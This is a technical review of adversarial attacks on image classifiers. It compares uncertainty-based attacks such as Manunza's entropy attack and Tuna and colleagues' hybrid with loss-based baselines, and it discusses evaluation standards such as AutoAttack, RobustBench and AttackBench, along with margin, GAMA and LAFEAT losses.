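In the master's thesis *On the Impact of Adversarial Training on Uncertainty Estimation*, Manunza (2021) used uncertainty to make perturbed pictures for training robust networks. Manunza first found that dropout and Bayesian networks were more uncertain on average about pictures perturbed by PGD than about clean ones, and then tested whether an attacker could perturb pictures by increasing the networks' uncertainty directly.

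The resulting "uncertainty targeted attack" is PGD with predictive entropy in place of the loss, computed from the average of several dropout passes. It takes all its steps without checking the prediction. Entropy and a variance-based measure gave similar results in early tests. Manunza chose entropy partly because other researchers had found that regularising a network's entropy improves robustness.

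In a two-dimensional example with two classes, PGD moved the points across the decision boundary and far into the other class, while the entropy attack moved them only as far as the boundary, as the calculation for two classes predicts.

The thesis then tests ordinary networks and networks trained on perturbed images. Here are the accuracies under multi-step attacks with ten random starts, with FGSM for comparison. The perturbation budget is 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, and the entropy attack uses five dropout passes per step.

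| Data and training | No attack | FGSM | PGD | Entropy attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 99.0% | 6.4% | 0% | 34.5% |
| MNIST, on FGSM pictures | 96% | 91% | 1% | 50% |
| MNIST, on PGD pictures | 97% | 89% | 75% | 94% |
| MNIST, on entropy pictures | 98% | 86% | 68% | 92% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 94.3% | 14.7% | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, on FGSM pictures | 84% | 91% | 0% | 2% |
| CIFAR-10, on PGD pictures | 82% | 54% | 49% | 76% |
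| CIFAR-10, on entropy pictures | 88% | 50% | 46% | 60% |

On the ordinary MNIST network, the entropy attack with fifty steps and ten starts did worse than one step of FGSM. A shorter version with ten steps and one start left 43.0% accuracy, but its steps were 0.01 each, so it could move a pixel by at most 0.1, although the limit was 0.3.

The entropy attack is much weaker than PGD against the CIFAR-10 network trained on PGD images. PGD fools this network on about 40% of the images it normally classifies correctly, and the entropy attack fools it on about 7%. The difference doesn't appear on the ordinary network in the same table, because both attacks reduce its accuracy to zero.

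A later paper, *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024), gives a reason to expect this of hardened networks in general. It studied attacks that push a network's uncertainty up or down without necessarily changing its answer. It argues from theory, and from experiments on several robust models listed on RobustBench, that defending a network against adversarial examples also makes its uncertainty harder to manipulate. If so, uncertainty would help an attacker least on the networks that are hardest to fool.

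In Manunza's thesis, the entropy perturbations on the ordinary networks cross the decision boundary for about 65% of the MNIST pictures that the network first gets right, and for all of the CIFAR-10 ones. Manunza's statement that these perturbations don't cross the boundary is therefore not true in general.

The claim holds for two classes but not for ten. When two classes tie and the other eight have zero probability, the entropy is log 2, or 0.69. If the correct class has a probability of 0.2, one rival 0.5 and another 0.3, the entropy is 1.03 and the answer is wrong. So an attack that increases the entropy can push an input past a two-way tie to a wrong answer, provided that it can raise the probability of a third class. This may be easier on CIFAR-10, where a blurry animal could be a cat, a dog or a deer, than on MNIST, where most digits have one or two plausible rivals. Manunza's explanation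 is that MNIST is easy, so the networks have very low uncertainty there and the attack has less effect. Both explanations may be true, but the thesis doesn't test either of them.

### Why the two studies disagree

On MNIST, Tuna and colleagues' uncertainty BIM-A succeeded on 76% of pictures with a budget of 0.15, while Manunza's attack succeeded on about 65% with twice that budget. Differences between the networks can't fully explain this gap, because Manunza's network was easier to fool with the loss, and PGD succeeded on every picture.

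The stopping rule probably matters most. Suppose a two-class network has a logit of 0.3 and each step on the entropy changes it by 0.4. The first step takes the logit to −0.1, which is an error. The gradient now points back towards the boundary, so the second step returns the logit to 0.3, and it keeps alternating between the two values. BIM-A stops after the first step, which counts as a success. An attack that always runs for fifty steps ends at 0.3, which counts as a failure. Tuna and colleagues' BIM-B, which also continues after the first error, has a success rate of 65.43% on MNIST. This is very close to Manunza's, but the two attacks behave differently past the boundary, and the match may be a coincidence.

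Random starts may not solve this. PGD keeps the result with the highest loss, which is usually a misclassified picture if any start produced one. If the entropy attack keeps the result with the highest entropy, as the analogy with PGD suggests, it may discard a picture that fooled the network in favour of one that ended in a near tie between classes.

The two teams also maximise different quantities, entropy in one case and dropout variance in the other. With two classes, the entropy gradient reverses at the decision boundary, so following it leads back to the boundary from either side. Dropout variance also depends on the logit's spread, so following it can move an image across the boundary if that spread happens to grow towards the wrong class.

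Manunza's two-dimensional example suggests that an attack on dropout entropy mainly moves inputs towards the decision boundary, whereas Tuna and colleagues motivate their attack by saying that it moves a picture to regions where the model has had no training. The dropout network's entropy was high along the boundary. When Manunza used a network whose last layer is a Gaussian process, which becomes less certain with distance from the training data, entropy was also high in regions without data, and the attack pushed some points there and others towards the boundary. An attacker who wants to move inputs away from the training data therefore needs a different measure of uncertainty from dropout entropy.

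Neither Manunza nor the follow-up work adds the loss to the entropy, so their results are not evidence against the hybrid. At the boundary, the loss still provides a direction away from the correct class, which the entropy does not.

### A weak attack can make good training data

Stopping at the boundary is a defect in an attack, but it may help in adversarial training. A picture keeps its original label even when PGD pushes it deep into another class, and if the budget is too large, that label becomes wrong. Pagliardini, Manunza and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing the Classification Margin with Uncertainty Driven Perturbations*, argue that any single budget will be too large for some pictures and too small for others. They measured the distance from each CIFAR-10 training picture to its nearest neighbour in another class and found that it varies widely. If a perturbation stops at the boundary,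 its size depends on how far the picture is from that boundary.

They illustrate the point with two classes on a line, at −1 and +1, where the best boundary is at 0. With a budget of 1.5, an attack on the loss moves the negative points to +0.5 and the positive ones to −0.5. This swaps the classes, so a network trained on these points gets every clean point wrong.

For perturbations that follow the uncertainty, the paper proves that the boundary tends towards the middle whatever the budget. The proof assumes that each perturbed point lies at random between the original point and the current boundary ω, and that each update moves the boundary a fraction η of the way towards a random spot between the two perturbed points. On average,

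new ω = (1 − η/2) · ω + (η/2) · midpoint.

With η = 0.2, a boundary at 0.5 moves to 0.45, then to 0.405, and so on towards 0. In practice, the training procedure picks the number of steps at random for each picture so that the perturbed points lie at varying distances.

In their main experiments, Pagliardini and colleagues compute the entropy from one network without dropout sampling, so that their attack uses the same amount of computation as PGD. This entropy doesn't measure epistemic uncertainty. They also observe that loss-based and entropy-based perturbations are the same when the budget is too small to reach the decision boundary, which agrees with the two-class calculation.

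They tested the trained networks with Croce and Hein's standard set of four attacks. For each training method, the table shows results at the training budget that gave the best average robustness. This budget was usually larger for entropy. In the first two rows, for example, it was 0.06 for entropy and 0.02 for PGD.

| Data and test budget | Trained with PGD | Trained with TRADES | Trained with entropy |
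|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.01 | 62.7% | 61.8% | 64.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.03 | 31.2% | 31.0% | 33.4% |
| SVHN, 0.01 | 75.7% | 72.9% | 79.3% |
| SVHN, 0.03 | 43.3% | 44.6% | 39.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.05 | 73.9% | 77.1% | 74.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.2 | 58.3% | 55.1% | 49.6% |

Entropy training compares well with PGD training at small budgets but falls behind at large ones on SVHN and Fashion-MNIST. The same happens on CIFAR-10 when the training set includes shifted and mirrored copies of the pictures, a standard practice. The network trained on entropy then has 76.9% accuracy at a budget of 0.01, compared with 72.9% for PGD, but 37.1% at 0.03, compared with 47.6%. It also classifies more clean pictures correctly, 87.5% against 83.8%. One would expect these results from training on a milder attack. Entropy training may be a good choice where the goal is accuracy on clean pictures with some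 robustness.

Manunza also found that fast training can benefit from replacing FGSM with a single entropy step. Networks trained on FGSM images can suddenly become accurate on those images but lose almost all accuracy under stronger attacks, as in the rows of the earlier table with 91% accuracy under FGSM and 0% or 1% under PGD. With the entropy step, robustness to PGD also declined during training on CIFAR-10, but later and less sharply. But with the Gaussian-process model in its standard form, both kinds of fast training were unstable and neither was clearly better.

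### A universal perturbation

Before these papers, *Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Prior Driven Uncertainty Approximation* (Liu, Ji and colleagues, 2019) used uncertainty to make a universal perturbation, which is one fixed pattern that fools a network when added to almost any picture. The attacker has access to the network but has no pictures from its training data.

Liu and colleagues use no pictures, so they have no predictions worth measuring and use the activity of the network's neurons instead. They feed the network the pattern alone, switch off random neurons, and adjust the pattern to make the remaining neurons in all the convolutional layers respond as strongly as possible, averaging over ten random draws. They call this "virtual" epistemic uncertainty because they reason that more active neurons mean a less certain network. It doesn't measure disagreement between the passes,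 as the dropout variance does. A second term keeps the pattern close to a texture of repeated shapes, because networks trained on ImageNet rely heavily on texture. The paper treats this term as aleatoric uncertainty, although it doesn't measure noise in the data.

GD-UAP, an earlier method, also maximises the neurons' responses but doesn't use dropout. Compared with GD-UAP, Liu and colleagues' dropout version raised the fooling rate on validation pictures by an average of 3.8 percentage points across six ImageNet networks, with a budget of 10 brightness levels. The gain was largest on GoogLeNet, from 51.6% to 61.4%, and smallest on VGG-19, from 40.7% to 41.7%. Adding the texture to GD-UAP raised the rate by 11.5 points on average, about three times as much as dropout did, and by 28 points on ResNet-50. On VGG-16, the texture image alone, without optimisation, fooled the network on 43.7% of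 pictures, compared with 45.5% for GD-UAP.

Even the 3.8 points may have little to do with uncertainty. Liu and colleagues also changed the optimiser so that it favours broad patterns over fine detail. Replacing it with a simple rescaling of the gradient cut the full method's rate on VGG-16 from 53.1% to 26.3%. When they removed only the dropout sampling, the attack did almost as well on the same network.

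## Is the hybrid attack's gain due to uncertainty or to an unequal comparison?

Tuna and colleagues compare their hybrid attack with loss-based BIM-A at the same budget ε and number of steps. The hybrid's success rate is 1.6 to 7.2 percentage points higher, depending on the dataset. But it also takes longer steps than BIM and computes 51 gradients per step, while BIM computes one. No published experiment separates the effects of these differences, so we can only infer how much each one matters from the printed settings and other researchers' tests.

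### Longer steps

The hybrid attack adds the signs of the two gradients, so a pixel moves by 2α where the signs agree and does not move where they disagree. Except at pixels where one gradient is exactly zero, each hybrid step is therefore a BIM step of size 2α that skips some pixels, and the uncertainty only affects which pixels are skipped.

The natural baseline is then BIM with a step of 2α, but the paper uses a step of α. Tuna and colleagues compared the gradients for two digits, and the signs disagreed at about 12% and 18% of the pixels, so the first hybrid step would average 1.77α for one digit and 1.63α for the other.

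This extra length makes the loss rise faster whether or not the uncertainty is informative. Let gᵢ be the entries of the loss gradient. As long as the loss is roughly linear over the step, the two attacks raise it by

BIM: α Σ |gᵢ| over all pixels,

hybrid: 2α Σ |gᵢ| over the pixels where the signs agree.

The hybrid attack raises the loss more than BIM whenever the pixels where its two gradients agree in sign account for more than half of the loss gradient's total absolute value. A copy of the loss gradient with a random 12% of its signs flipped would work as well as a real uncertainty gradient, raising the loss about 1.8 times as fast as BIM on average. By the same formula, a BIM step of 2α would raise the loss faster than either. Leaving the disagreeing pixels unchanged can help only later in the attack, if it leads to a better region of a curved loss surface.

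A faster climb raises the success rate only if BIM has too few steps, and the printed settings suggest that it might. On CIFAR-10, BIM takes five steps of 0.3ε. If the first two move a pixel the wrong way, to +0.6ε, the other three can bring it back only to −0.3ε. With steps of 0.6ε, the pixel would reach the limit at +ε after two steps and −0.8ε after five. On MNIST, BIM takes ten steps of 0.2ε, just enough to move a pixel from one limit to the other. The hybrid attack needs only five steps to do this if the pixel's signs agree at every step.

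The single-image demonstrations fit this explanation. Doubling the step length should halve the number of steps, and the hybrid attack needed 2 steps to the loss-based attack's 4 in the preprint, and 6 to its 11 in the journal version. Under the ten-step limit that the paper lists for MNIST, the loss-based attack would fail on the journal version's digit and the hybrid would succeed, but a loss-based attack with twice the step length would probably have succeeded too.

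Step size alone can change results by more than the hybrid's gain. Croce and Hein ran PGD on 43 defended networks with three step sizes, always with 100 steps and five starts. For most of the CIFAR-10 networks, accuracy under attack barely changed when the step size increased from ε/10 to ε/4. But when it increased from ε/10 to 2ε, one network's accuracy fell from 67.4% to 57.3%, while another's rose from 1.9% to 9.7%. Longer steps therefore don't always strengthen the attack, and only a direct test could show their effect in a ten-step attack on an undefended network.

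Step length is unlikely to explain FGSM's result on Fashion-MNIST. FGSM takes a single step of size ε whichever gradient it follows, so its loss-based and uncertainty-based versions move pixels equally far. Yet the uncertainty version's success rate was 3.6 points higher on Fashion-MNIST, while the two were within a point of each other on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The hybrid attack also gained most on Fashion-MNIST. The uncertainty gradient seems to contain something useful on that network, though the benefit may come from averaging over 50 dropout passes, or from a weakness of cross-entropy that another loss would fix.

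### Fifty-one gradients instead of one

*Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget* (2025) describes the cost of an ordinary iterative attack: one forward pass per step to evaluate the loss and one backward pass to get its gradient. BIM therefore uses two passes per step. The hybrid, with 50 dropout samples and one loss gradient, uses 102. These are the totals for a picture that resists to the end:

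| Dataset | Steps | Passes, BIM | Passes, hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST and Fashion-MNIST | 10 | 20 | 1,020 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 10 | 510 |

Extra passes don't produce successes by themselves. The attack that follows uncertainty alone uses 1,000 passes on MNIST and still does worse than BIM does with 20. The imbalance still matters, because an attacker who follows only the loss could also have used the extra passes.

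With 1,020 passes, such an attacker could run 51 ten-step attacks from different random starts, or a single attack of 510 steps. To match the hybrid on MNIST, the 50 additional starts would have to succeed on about 15% of the pictures that resisted the first attack. If every start had the same independent chance of success on each of those pictures, that chance would need to be only 0.33%. On Fashion-MNIST, where the hybrid's gain was 42% of BIM's failures, it would need to be 1.1%. In practice, the chance would vary between pictures, and some may have no adversarial example within the perturbation budget, in which case restarts would never help.

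Mądry and colleagues' MNIST experiment involved almost the same increase in computation. Going from 40 steps and one start to 100 steps and twenty starts required 50 times as many gradients and lowered the network's accuracy by 3.9 points, compared with the hybrid's gain of 2.6 points on MNIST. Their network was adversarially trained, so the figure doesn't carry over directly, but it shows that a loss-only attack can become stronger with fifty times the computation.

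### Could the gain be chance?

The MNIST network classified 99.05% of the 10,000 test pictures correctly, which leaves 9,905 to attack. BIM succeeded on 82.56% of them and the hybrid on 85.14%. The standard error of the first rate is

√(0.8256 × 0.1744 / 9,905) = 0.38 percentage points,

and that of the second is 0.36. If the two attacks' results were independent, the difference would have a standard error of √(0.38² + 0.36²) = 0.52 points. The gain of 2.58 points is five times as large.

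Both attacks used the same pictures, and a picture that resists one attack is more likely to resist the other, so the true standard error is probably smaller. If the hybrid succeeded on every picture that BIM did, the standard error would be only 0.16 points. If the results were independent, the gain would be about 14 standard errors on Fashion-MNIST and 3.6 on CIFAR-10. A lucky selection of test pictures is therefore very unlikely to explain any of the three gains.

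This calculation treats each trained network as fixed, so it doesn't measure how much the gain would vary with retraining. The paper's two versions offer a little evidence. Loss-based FGSM involves no randomness, yet its success rate on MNIST was 47.34% in the preprint and 46.81% in the journal. The network, the pictures or the code must therefore have changed, but the hybrid's gain stayed nearly the same. Measuring the variation properly would require training several networks from different random seeds, which would take little compute because the networks are small. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* did this for a similar Fashion-MNIST network, with three seeds and three PGD restarts per picture.

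That paper also recorded the step at which PGD first succeeded on each image. This number distinguished more robust networks from less robust ones better than the change in loss during the attack did. But using it to compare two attacks is fair only if their steps are the same length. The single-image demonstrations compare step counts without adjusting for step length.

### What the comparison left out

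Tuna and colleagues didn't test restarts, a margin loss or any defended network. They write that they wanted to show that quantities other than the loss can be exploited, not to propose the most powerful attack. The success of the attacks that follow uncertainty alone is enough to support that claim, but not their stronger claim that uncertainty corrects a flaw in loss-based attacks, because simpler corrections might have given the same gain.

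Because no defended networks were tested, a difference between the attacks can also show up only at some perturbation budgets. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a comparison of image classifiers, found that a standard set of strong attacks lowered the accuracy of nearly all undefended models to below 10%, which leaves little room for a better attack to lower it further. The tiny CIFAR-10 budget avoids this problem, but a gain there may not appear at other budgets. Testing a range of budgets would show whether it does.

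### How researchers compare attacks now

The standard set of attacks is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020. It has four parts, all with fixed settings:

- Auto-PGD on cross-entropy, for 100 steps.
- Auto-PGD on a margin loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the logits, for 100 steps towards each of nine wrong classes.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction, also for 100 steps towards each of nine classes.
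- Square Attack, a random search without gradients, for up to 5,000 queries.

An image counts as robust only if it survives all four of AutoAttack's attacks. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic defended models. For 48 of them, accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported, and for 13 the gap was more than ten points. One CIFAR-10 model had 89.5% accuracy under the first attack and 0% under the second. An attack could beat cross-entropy by a wide margin on such a model and still be weaker than existing attacks.

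RobustBench uses AutoAttack to rank defended models. It excludes models whose gradients are generally zero, models that behave randomly and models that run an optimisation loop before answering. Croce and colleagues explain that these usually require an adaptive attack, designed for the particular defence. They also recommend the benchmark's collection of models for testing new attacks. Researchers often test an attack on just one or two well-known defended networks, but a new attack can easily be tuned to such a network without being better in general. On the best known, Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, the two strongest attacks differed by only 0.03 points.

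RobustBench compares defences, whereas *AttackBench* compares attacks. It stops every attack after 2,000 forward and backward passes per picture. Under this limit, BIM can take 1,000 steps, but the hybrid with 50 dropout samples can take only 19. The score covers all budgets at once. For each picture, the benchmark records the smallest perturbation that each attack found. From these it draws a curve of accuracy against budget for every attack, and another for an ideal attack that combines the best results of all of them. If ρ is the model's clean accuracy and ε₀ is the budget at which the ideal attack brings accuracy to zero, then

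score = (ρε₀ − area under the attack's curve) / (ρε₀ − area under the ideal curve).

If the clean accuracy is 0.9, ε₀ is 10 levels, the ideal area is 3 and the attack's area is 4, the score is (9 − 4)/(9 − 3) = 0.83.

Under the max norm on CIFAR-10, the best attack, a targeted Auto-PGD, scored 97.6%. Plain BIM scored 94.6% using about 1,000 gradients per picture, roughly 200 times as many as in its CIFAR-10 comparison with the hybrid. So BIM is a strong attack if it has enough computation.

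Attacks given equal computation may not use it equally well. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, report that Auto-PGD scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 with one library's code and 26% with another's. According to *AttackBench*, the main difference was that the weaker version used five random starts instead of one and reached the computation limit before trying smaller perturbations. So it would be unfair to give the loss-only attack 51 restarts by default and treat the result as the best it can achieve.

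AutoAttack is still the standard tool, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), but it has known weaknesses. It measured one model's robust accuracy at 18.5%, and Croce and colleagues lowered this to 7.4% just by running Square Attack from 30 starts. AutoAttack now prints a warning if Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks have finished, because this suggests that the gradients are misleading. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) runs a similar check on its own defence and finds that Square Attack is weaker than each of the gradient-based attacks, as expected if the gradients are reliable.

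A second weakness is that AutoAttack tests a single budget and can't show how far its result is from the best possible one. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) assembled sets of attacks that look for the smallest successful perturbation within a chosen number of passes. Under the max norm, these sets did at least as well as AutoAttack on up to 10 of 13 defences that played no part in choosing the attacks. For perturbations limited by Euclidean length, they did so on 12 of 13 with 4,000 passes, while AutoAttack used up to 7,566. AutoAttack's rankings also depended heavily on the budget. On ImageNet, all ten models moved by at least two places when the budget changed.

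*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) raises a third objection, that simple detectors can recognise most of the perturbations AutoAttack makes at 8/255. This matters less when comparing two attacks on a classifier that has no detector.

Even small shortcuts in evaluation can change accuracy enough to affect this comparison. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) saved computation by omitting FAB, cutting the number of steps from 100 to 40 and using a quarter of the test images. It reported accuracies about half a percentage point higher than RobustBench's for the same models, a difference almost a third the size of the hybrid's gain on CIFAR-10.

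*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) summarises a widely used 2019 checklist by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, which says evaluators should use adaptive attacks, apply several kinds of attack and verify that the attacks have converged. Convergence would be the easiest of these to check for the hybrid's baseline, BIM. The check would only require running BIM for 20, 50 and 100 steps to see whether its success rate still rises. If it does, the published comparison stopped BIM too early.

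### A fair test

A fair test would use the same pictures, budgets, starting points and stopping rule for every attack. It would compare the hybrid with at least four others:

1. BIM with a step of 2α. This keeps the hybrid's longer step and removes the uncertainty.
2. BIM with a step of 2α that leaves out randomly chosen pixels, as many at each step as the hybrid would.
3. The hybrid with the average loss gradient over the 50 dropout passes in place of the uncertainty gradient. This uses the same passes but ignores how much they disagree.
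4. Auto-PGD on a margin loss, with as many passes as the hybrid, divided between steps and restarts in whatever way works best on a separate set of pictures.

The random pixels left out in the second attack should have loss gradients of about the same size as the pixels the hybrid leaves out. If the loss and uncertainty gradients have opposite signs mostly where the loss gradient is small, leaving out those pixels weakens the hybrid only a little, while leaving out pixels completely at random weakens an attack more. A second signal made of purely random signs would be a poor control, because it would leave out half the pixels instead of 12% or 18%.

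The first three attacks should take as many steps as the hybrid, because their purpose is to find the cause of its gain. The first two use fewer passes than the hybrid for the same number of steps, so the tester can also equalise the computation by using the remaining passes for restarts and reporting those results separately. The tester should also choose the best step size for each attack from the same short list, in case 2α suits one of them better than the others.

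| Result | Explanation it favours |
|---|---|
| BIM with a step of 2α matches the hybrid | Step length |
| It falls short, but leaving out random pixels closes the gap | A less regular path, which any noise could provide |
| Only the averaged loss gradient matches the hybrid | Averaging over dropout passes, rather than their disagreement |
| The hybrid beats the first three, but Auto-PGD matches it | Uncertainty is informative but not worth its computation |
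| The hybrid beats all four | Uncertainty finds adversarial examples that the loss misses at equal cost |

The tester should train at least five networks for each dataset. If the gain varied between networks with a standard deviation of one point, the average over five would have a standard error of 0.45 points, so a true gain of 2.6 points would be clearly visible. Publishing which pictures each attack succeeded on would also help, since two attacks with the same success rate may succeed on different pictures.

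The test also needs several defended models from RobustBench, at the benchmark's usual budgets. Monte Carlo dropout requires dropout layers, so the tester would have to add them to any model that lacks them and choose a dropout rate. The added layers would be active only while the attack computes the uncertainty, so the model it has to fool would stay deterministic, as RobustBench requires.

Step length seems the most likely explanation for the hybrid attack's gain on MNIST and CIFAR-10, because following the uncertainty gradient alone gives no clear advantage on those datasets at equal step length. Fashion-MNIST is the best place to look for a real contribution from uncertainty, and the third and fourth attacks would be the most informative to run on it.

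## Do other added signals beat a well-chosen loss?

Tuna and colleagues compared their hybrid attack only with attacks on cross-entropy, which is one of the easier losses to beat. Other teams have added different signals to attacks and tested them on defended networks, comparing them with stronger attacks and accounting for computation. Most of these attacks beat cross-entropy by a few percentage points, and sometimes by far more. But much of the gain comes from changing the loss or the step size at the same time, and little of it remains against a strong attack without the added signal.

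### Replacing the loss

An attacker can replace cross-entropy with another loss or add a signal to the loss. New attacks often do both, so their gain over cross-entropy doesn't show how much the added signal contributed.

The most common replacement is the margin loss,

M(x, y) = max z(i) − z(y), with the maximum over the wrong classes i.

The margin loss is above zero exactly when the model misclassifies the input, and its gradient doesn't shrink when the model is confident. Suppose the correct class has a logit of 10 and two wrong classes have logits of 2 and 1. Cross-entropy weights the gradients of the three logits by −0.00046, +0.00034 and +0.00012. The margin loss weights them by −1, +1 and 0, so the gradient isn't lost to rounding, and the only wrong logit it pushes up is the highest one.

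Croce and Hein's difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss divides the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. In the example, it is −8/9, or about −0.89. If a defence multiplies every logit by 100, the DLR loss stays the same, whereas cross-entropy rounds to zero.

Sven Gowal and colleagues introduced the multi-targeted attack in 2019. It runs once for each wrong class t, maximising z(t) − z(y), and succeeds if any run does. Trying every class helps because a single run may pursue one that can't be reached within the budget. Ten classes require nine runs, so testers with less computation target only the few most likely classes.

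Sriramanan and colleagues measured these losses on ten defended CIFAR-10 networks, with a budget of about 8/255 and 100 steps per run. Auto-PGD lowered accuracy more with the DLR loss than with cross-entropy on seven networks, by 0.9 to 2.8 points, and less on the other three, by up to 1.25 points. The multi-targeted attack on the five most likely wrong classes lowered accuracy more than the DLR loss with five restarts on all ten networks, by 0.7 to 3.0 points. Both used 500 steps in total.

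The plain margin loss has a mixed record. On a network trained with TRADES, Sriramanan and colleagues lowered accuracy from 55.61% to 54.19% by switching from cross-entropy to the margin loss. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Imbalanced Gradients*, attacked 17 defended networks and found the margin loss stronger than cross-entropy on only two. Their cross-entropy attack had five random starts and the margin attack may have had fewer, which would explain some of the difference. An attack's step sizes also matter. On a network trained by adversarial interpolation, a multi-targeted margin attack with small fixed steps left 66.30% accuracy, while a multi-targeted DLR attack with Auto-PGD's steps, which start large and then shrink, left 37.53%.

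### A distance term that fades out

The Guided Adversarial Margin Attack (GAMA) of Sriramanan and colleagues adds a signal in the strict sense. Let p be the class probabilities for the clean picture and q those for the perturbed one. GAMA maximises

max q(i) − q(y) + λ Σ_c (q(c) − p(c))²,

again with the maximum over the wrong classes. The first part is a margin loss on probabilities, and the second rewards the attack for moving the prediction away from where it started. The weight λ begins at 50 and falls in a straight line to zero over the first 25 steps. The remaining 75 steps of a 100-step attack follow the margin alone.

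The gradient of the added term is 2λ Σ_c (q(c) − p(c)) ∇q(c), so it weights each class by how far its probability has already moved. Suppose the clean probabilities are 0.70 for the correct class and 0.20 and 0.10 for two others, and an early step changes them to 0.60, 0.21 and 0.19.

| Class | Weight from the margin | Weight from the added term, λ = 50 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | −1 | −10 | −11 |
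| Second | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Third | 0 | +9 | +9 |

The margin alone would push towards the second class, which still has a higher probability than the third. GAMA pushes mainly towards the third, which the perturbation has affected far more so far. Sriramanan and colleagues compare this to momentum, since each step takes the earlier ones into account.

Like uncertainty, the added term wouldn't reliably lead to an error by itself, because it rewards any change in the probabilities, including a rise in the model's confidence in the right answer. That is one reason to gradually reduce its weight.

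Sriramanan and colleagues illustrate the fading with a function of one variable,

F(x) = 1 − x(x − 2)(x + 1)².

F has a low peak at x = −1, where its value is 1, and a much higher one at x ≈ 1.37, where its value is 5.85. Between them it dips to 0.65. If the clean picture is x = −2, an attacker who starts there and climbs in small steps stops at the low peak.

Suppose the attacker now adds λ(x + 2)², which is λ times the squared distance from the start. With λ = 1, the slope at x = −1 rises from 0 to 2, so the low peak disappears and the sum rises all the way from x = −2 to a single peak at about 1.70. As λ shrinks, this peak moves back to 1.37, and the attacker follows it. If λ had stayed at 1, the attacker would have remained at 1.70, where F is only 4.7.

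The decay therefore preserves the final objective, because the attacker climbs only F once λ is zero. It doesn't guarantee that the attacker reaches the highest peak. In this example, the low peak reappears when λ falls below about 0.32, so an attacker who hasn't passed it by then gets stuck there.

One experiment on the TRADES network separates replacing the loss from adding to it. These are the accuracies left by a single run with a budget of 0.031:

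| What the attack maximises | 100 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 55.61% | 56.70% |
| Margin of the logits | 54.19% | 55.04% |
| Margin of the probabilities | 53.94% | 54.87% |
| Margin of the probabilities and the distance term | 53.73% | 54.96% |
| Full GAMA | 53.29% | 54.95% |

With 100 steps, GAMA beats cross-entropy by 2.32 points. Changing the loss accounts for 1.67 of those points and the distance term for 0.21. The remaining 0.44 seem to come from the starting noise, which shifts every pixel up or down by the full ε. This noise appears to be the only difference between the bottom two rows. With ten steps, where λ stayed constant, the distance term gained nothing. The ten-step result is the closer comparison for Tuna and colleagues' attacks, which took five or ten steps.

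On the ten defended networks, one run of GAMA left accuracy 0.9 to 2.3 points lower than the better of the two Auto-PGD attacks did with the same number of steps. GAMA had no such advantage over the multi-targeted attack. With 500 steps each, GAMA did better on four networks, worse on five and the same on one, and the resulting accuracies never differed by more than 0.21 points.

Adding the distance term to the multi-targeted attack still helps a little. When Sriramanan and colleagues did this, accuracy fell by 0.14 to 0.35 points on all ten networks. A gain on every network is unlikely to be luck, but the average is a quarter of a point, and the starting noise may account for part of it. They report a larger advantage on ImageNet, where targeting each of the thousand classes takes a lot of compute.

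### Scores from hidden layers

Every attack so far uses the network's final scores. If a defence makes those scores less useful for guiding an attack, an attacker might do better by using the hidden layers. *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models* (2019) reported that these layers remain easy to disturb in adversarially trained networks, but its attack based on this finding did only about as well as PGD.

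Yu, Gao and Xu (2021), in *LAFEAT*, made the idea into a stronger attack, which works as follows:

1. Attach a small classifier to each hidden block. It averages each channel over the picture and applies one linear layer. Train these classifiers on the training set and leave the network itself unchanged.
2. Attack the output together with one hidden block at a time, and keep the block that helps most. This is usually the second to last.
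3. At each step, combine the hidden scores h with the output scores z and follow the gradient of the cross-entropy of the combination.
4. Drop the hidden scores once they favour a wrong class, and attack the output alone.

The combination is

b · h/m(h) + (1 − b) · z/m(z),

where m is the correct class's score minus that of its strongest rival, and b sets the share of the hidden layer. The attacker tries several values of b. Dividing by m puts both sets of scores on the same scale. It also keeps the correct class exactly one unit or more ahead of any rival, and never far ahead of its closest one when the two sets of scores have the same rival, so the probability of the correct class can't exceed 0.73 in that case and the loss doesn't vanish.

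Yu and colleagues attacked 20 defended CIFAR-10 networks at about 8/255. They compared LAFEAT with AutoAttack, the standard set of four attacks. Three of the networks show the range of results:

| Defence | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack | LAFEAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stylized adversarial defence | 78.68% | 13.42% | 11.16% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 73.13% | 36.45% | 35.24% |
| TRADES | 55.50% | 53.08% | 52.98% |

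LAFEAT beats PGD by more than 67 points on the first network, but AutoAttack had already found nearly all of those errors. LAFEAT's gain over AutoAttack is 0.06 to 0.16 points on 12 of the 20 networks and 0.2 to 2.3 points on the other eight. On most of those eight, PGD had overestimated the accuracy by 20 points or more, so the model's output was already unreliable for guiding attacks.

LAFEAT and AutoAttack used roughly equal computation. LAFEAT needs at most 6,000 forward passes per image and AutoAttack at most 8,300. But up to 5,000 of AutoAttack's passes belong to Square Attack, which uses no gradients, while LAFEAT needs a gradient for every pass. LAFEAT's saving in computation is therefore smaller than its saving in passes.

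LAFEAT also changes the loss, the step sizes and the target classes, so the hidden layer accounts for only part of its improvement. Yu and colleagues tested all 16 combinations of these four changes on 14 defences. The complete attack beat AutoAttack on all 14, and without the hidden layer it still beat AutoAttack on nine. On average, adding the hidden layer lowered accuracy more than any other change did. But the tests added the hidden layer together with the search over b, which repeats the attack, so some of the benefit may come from the repeats.

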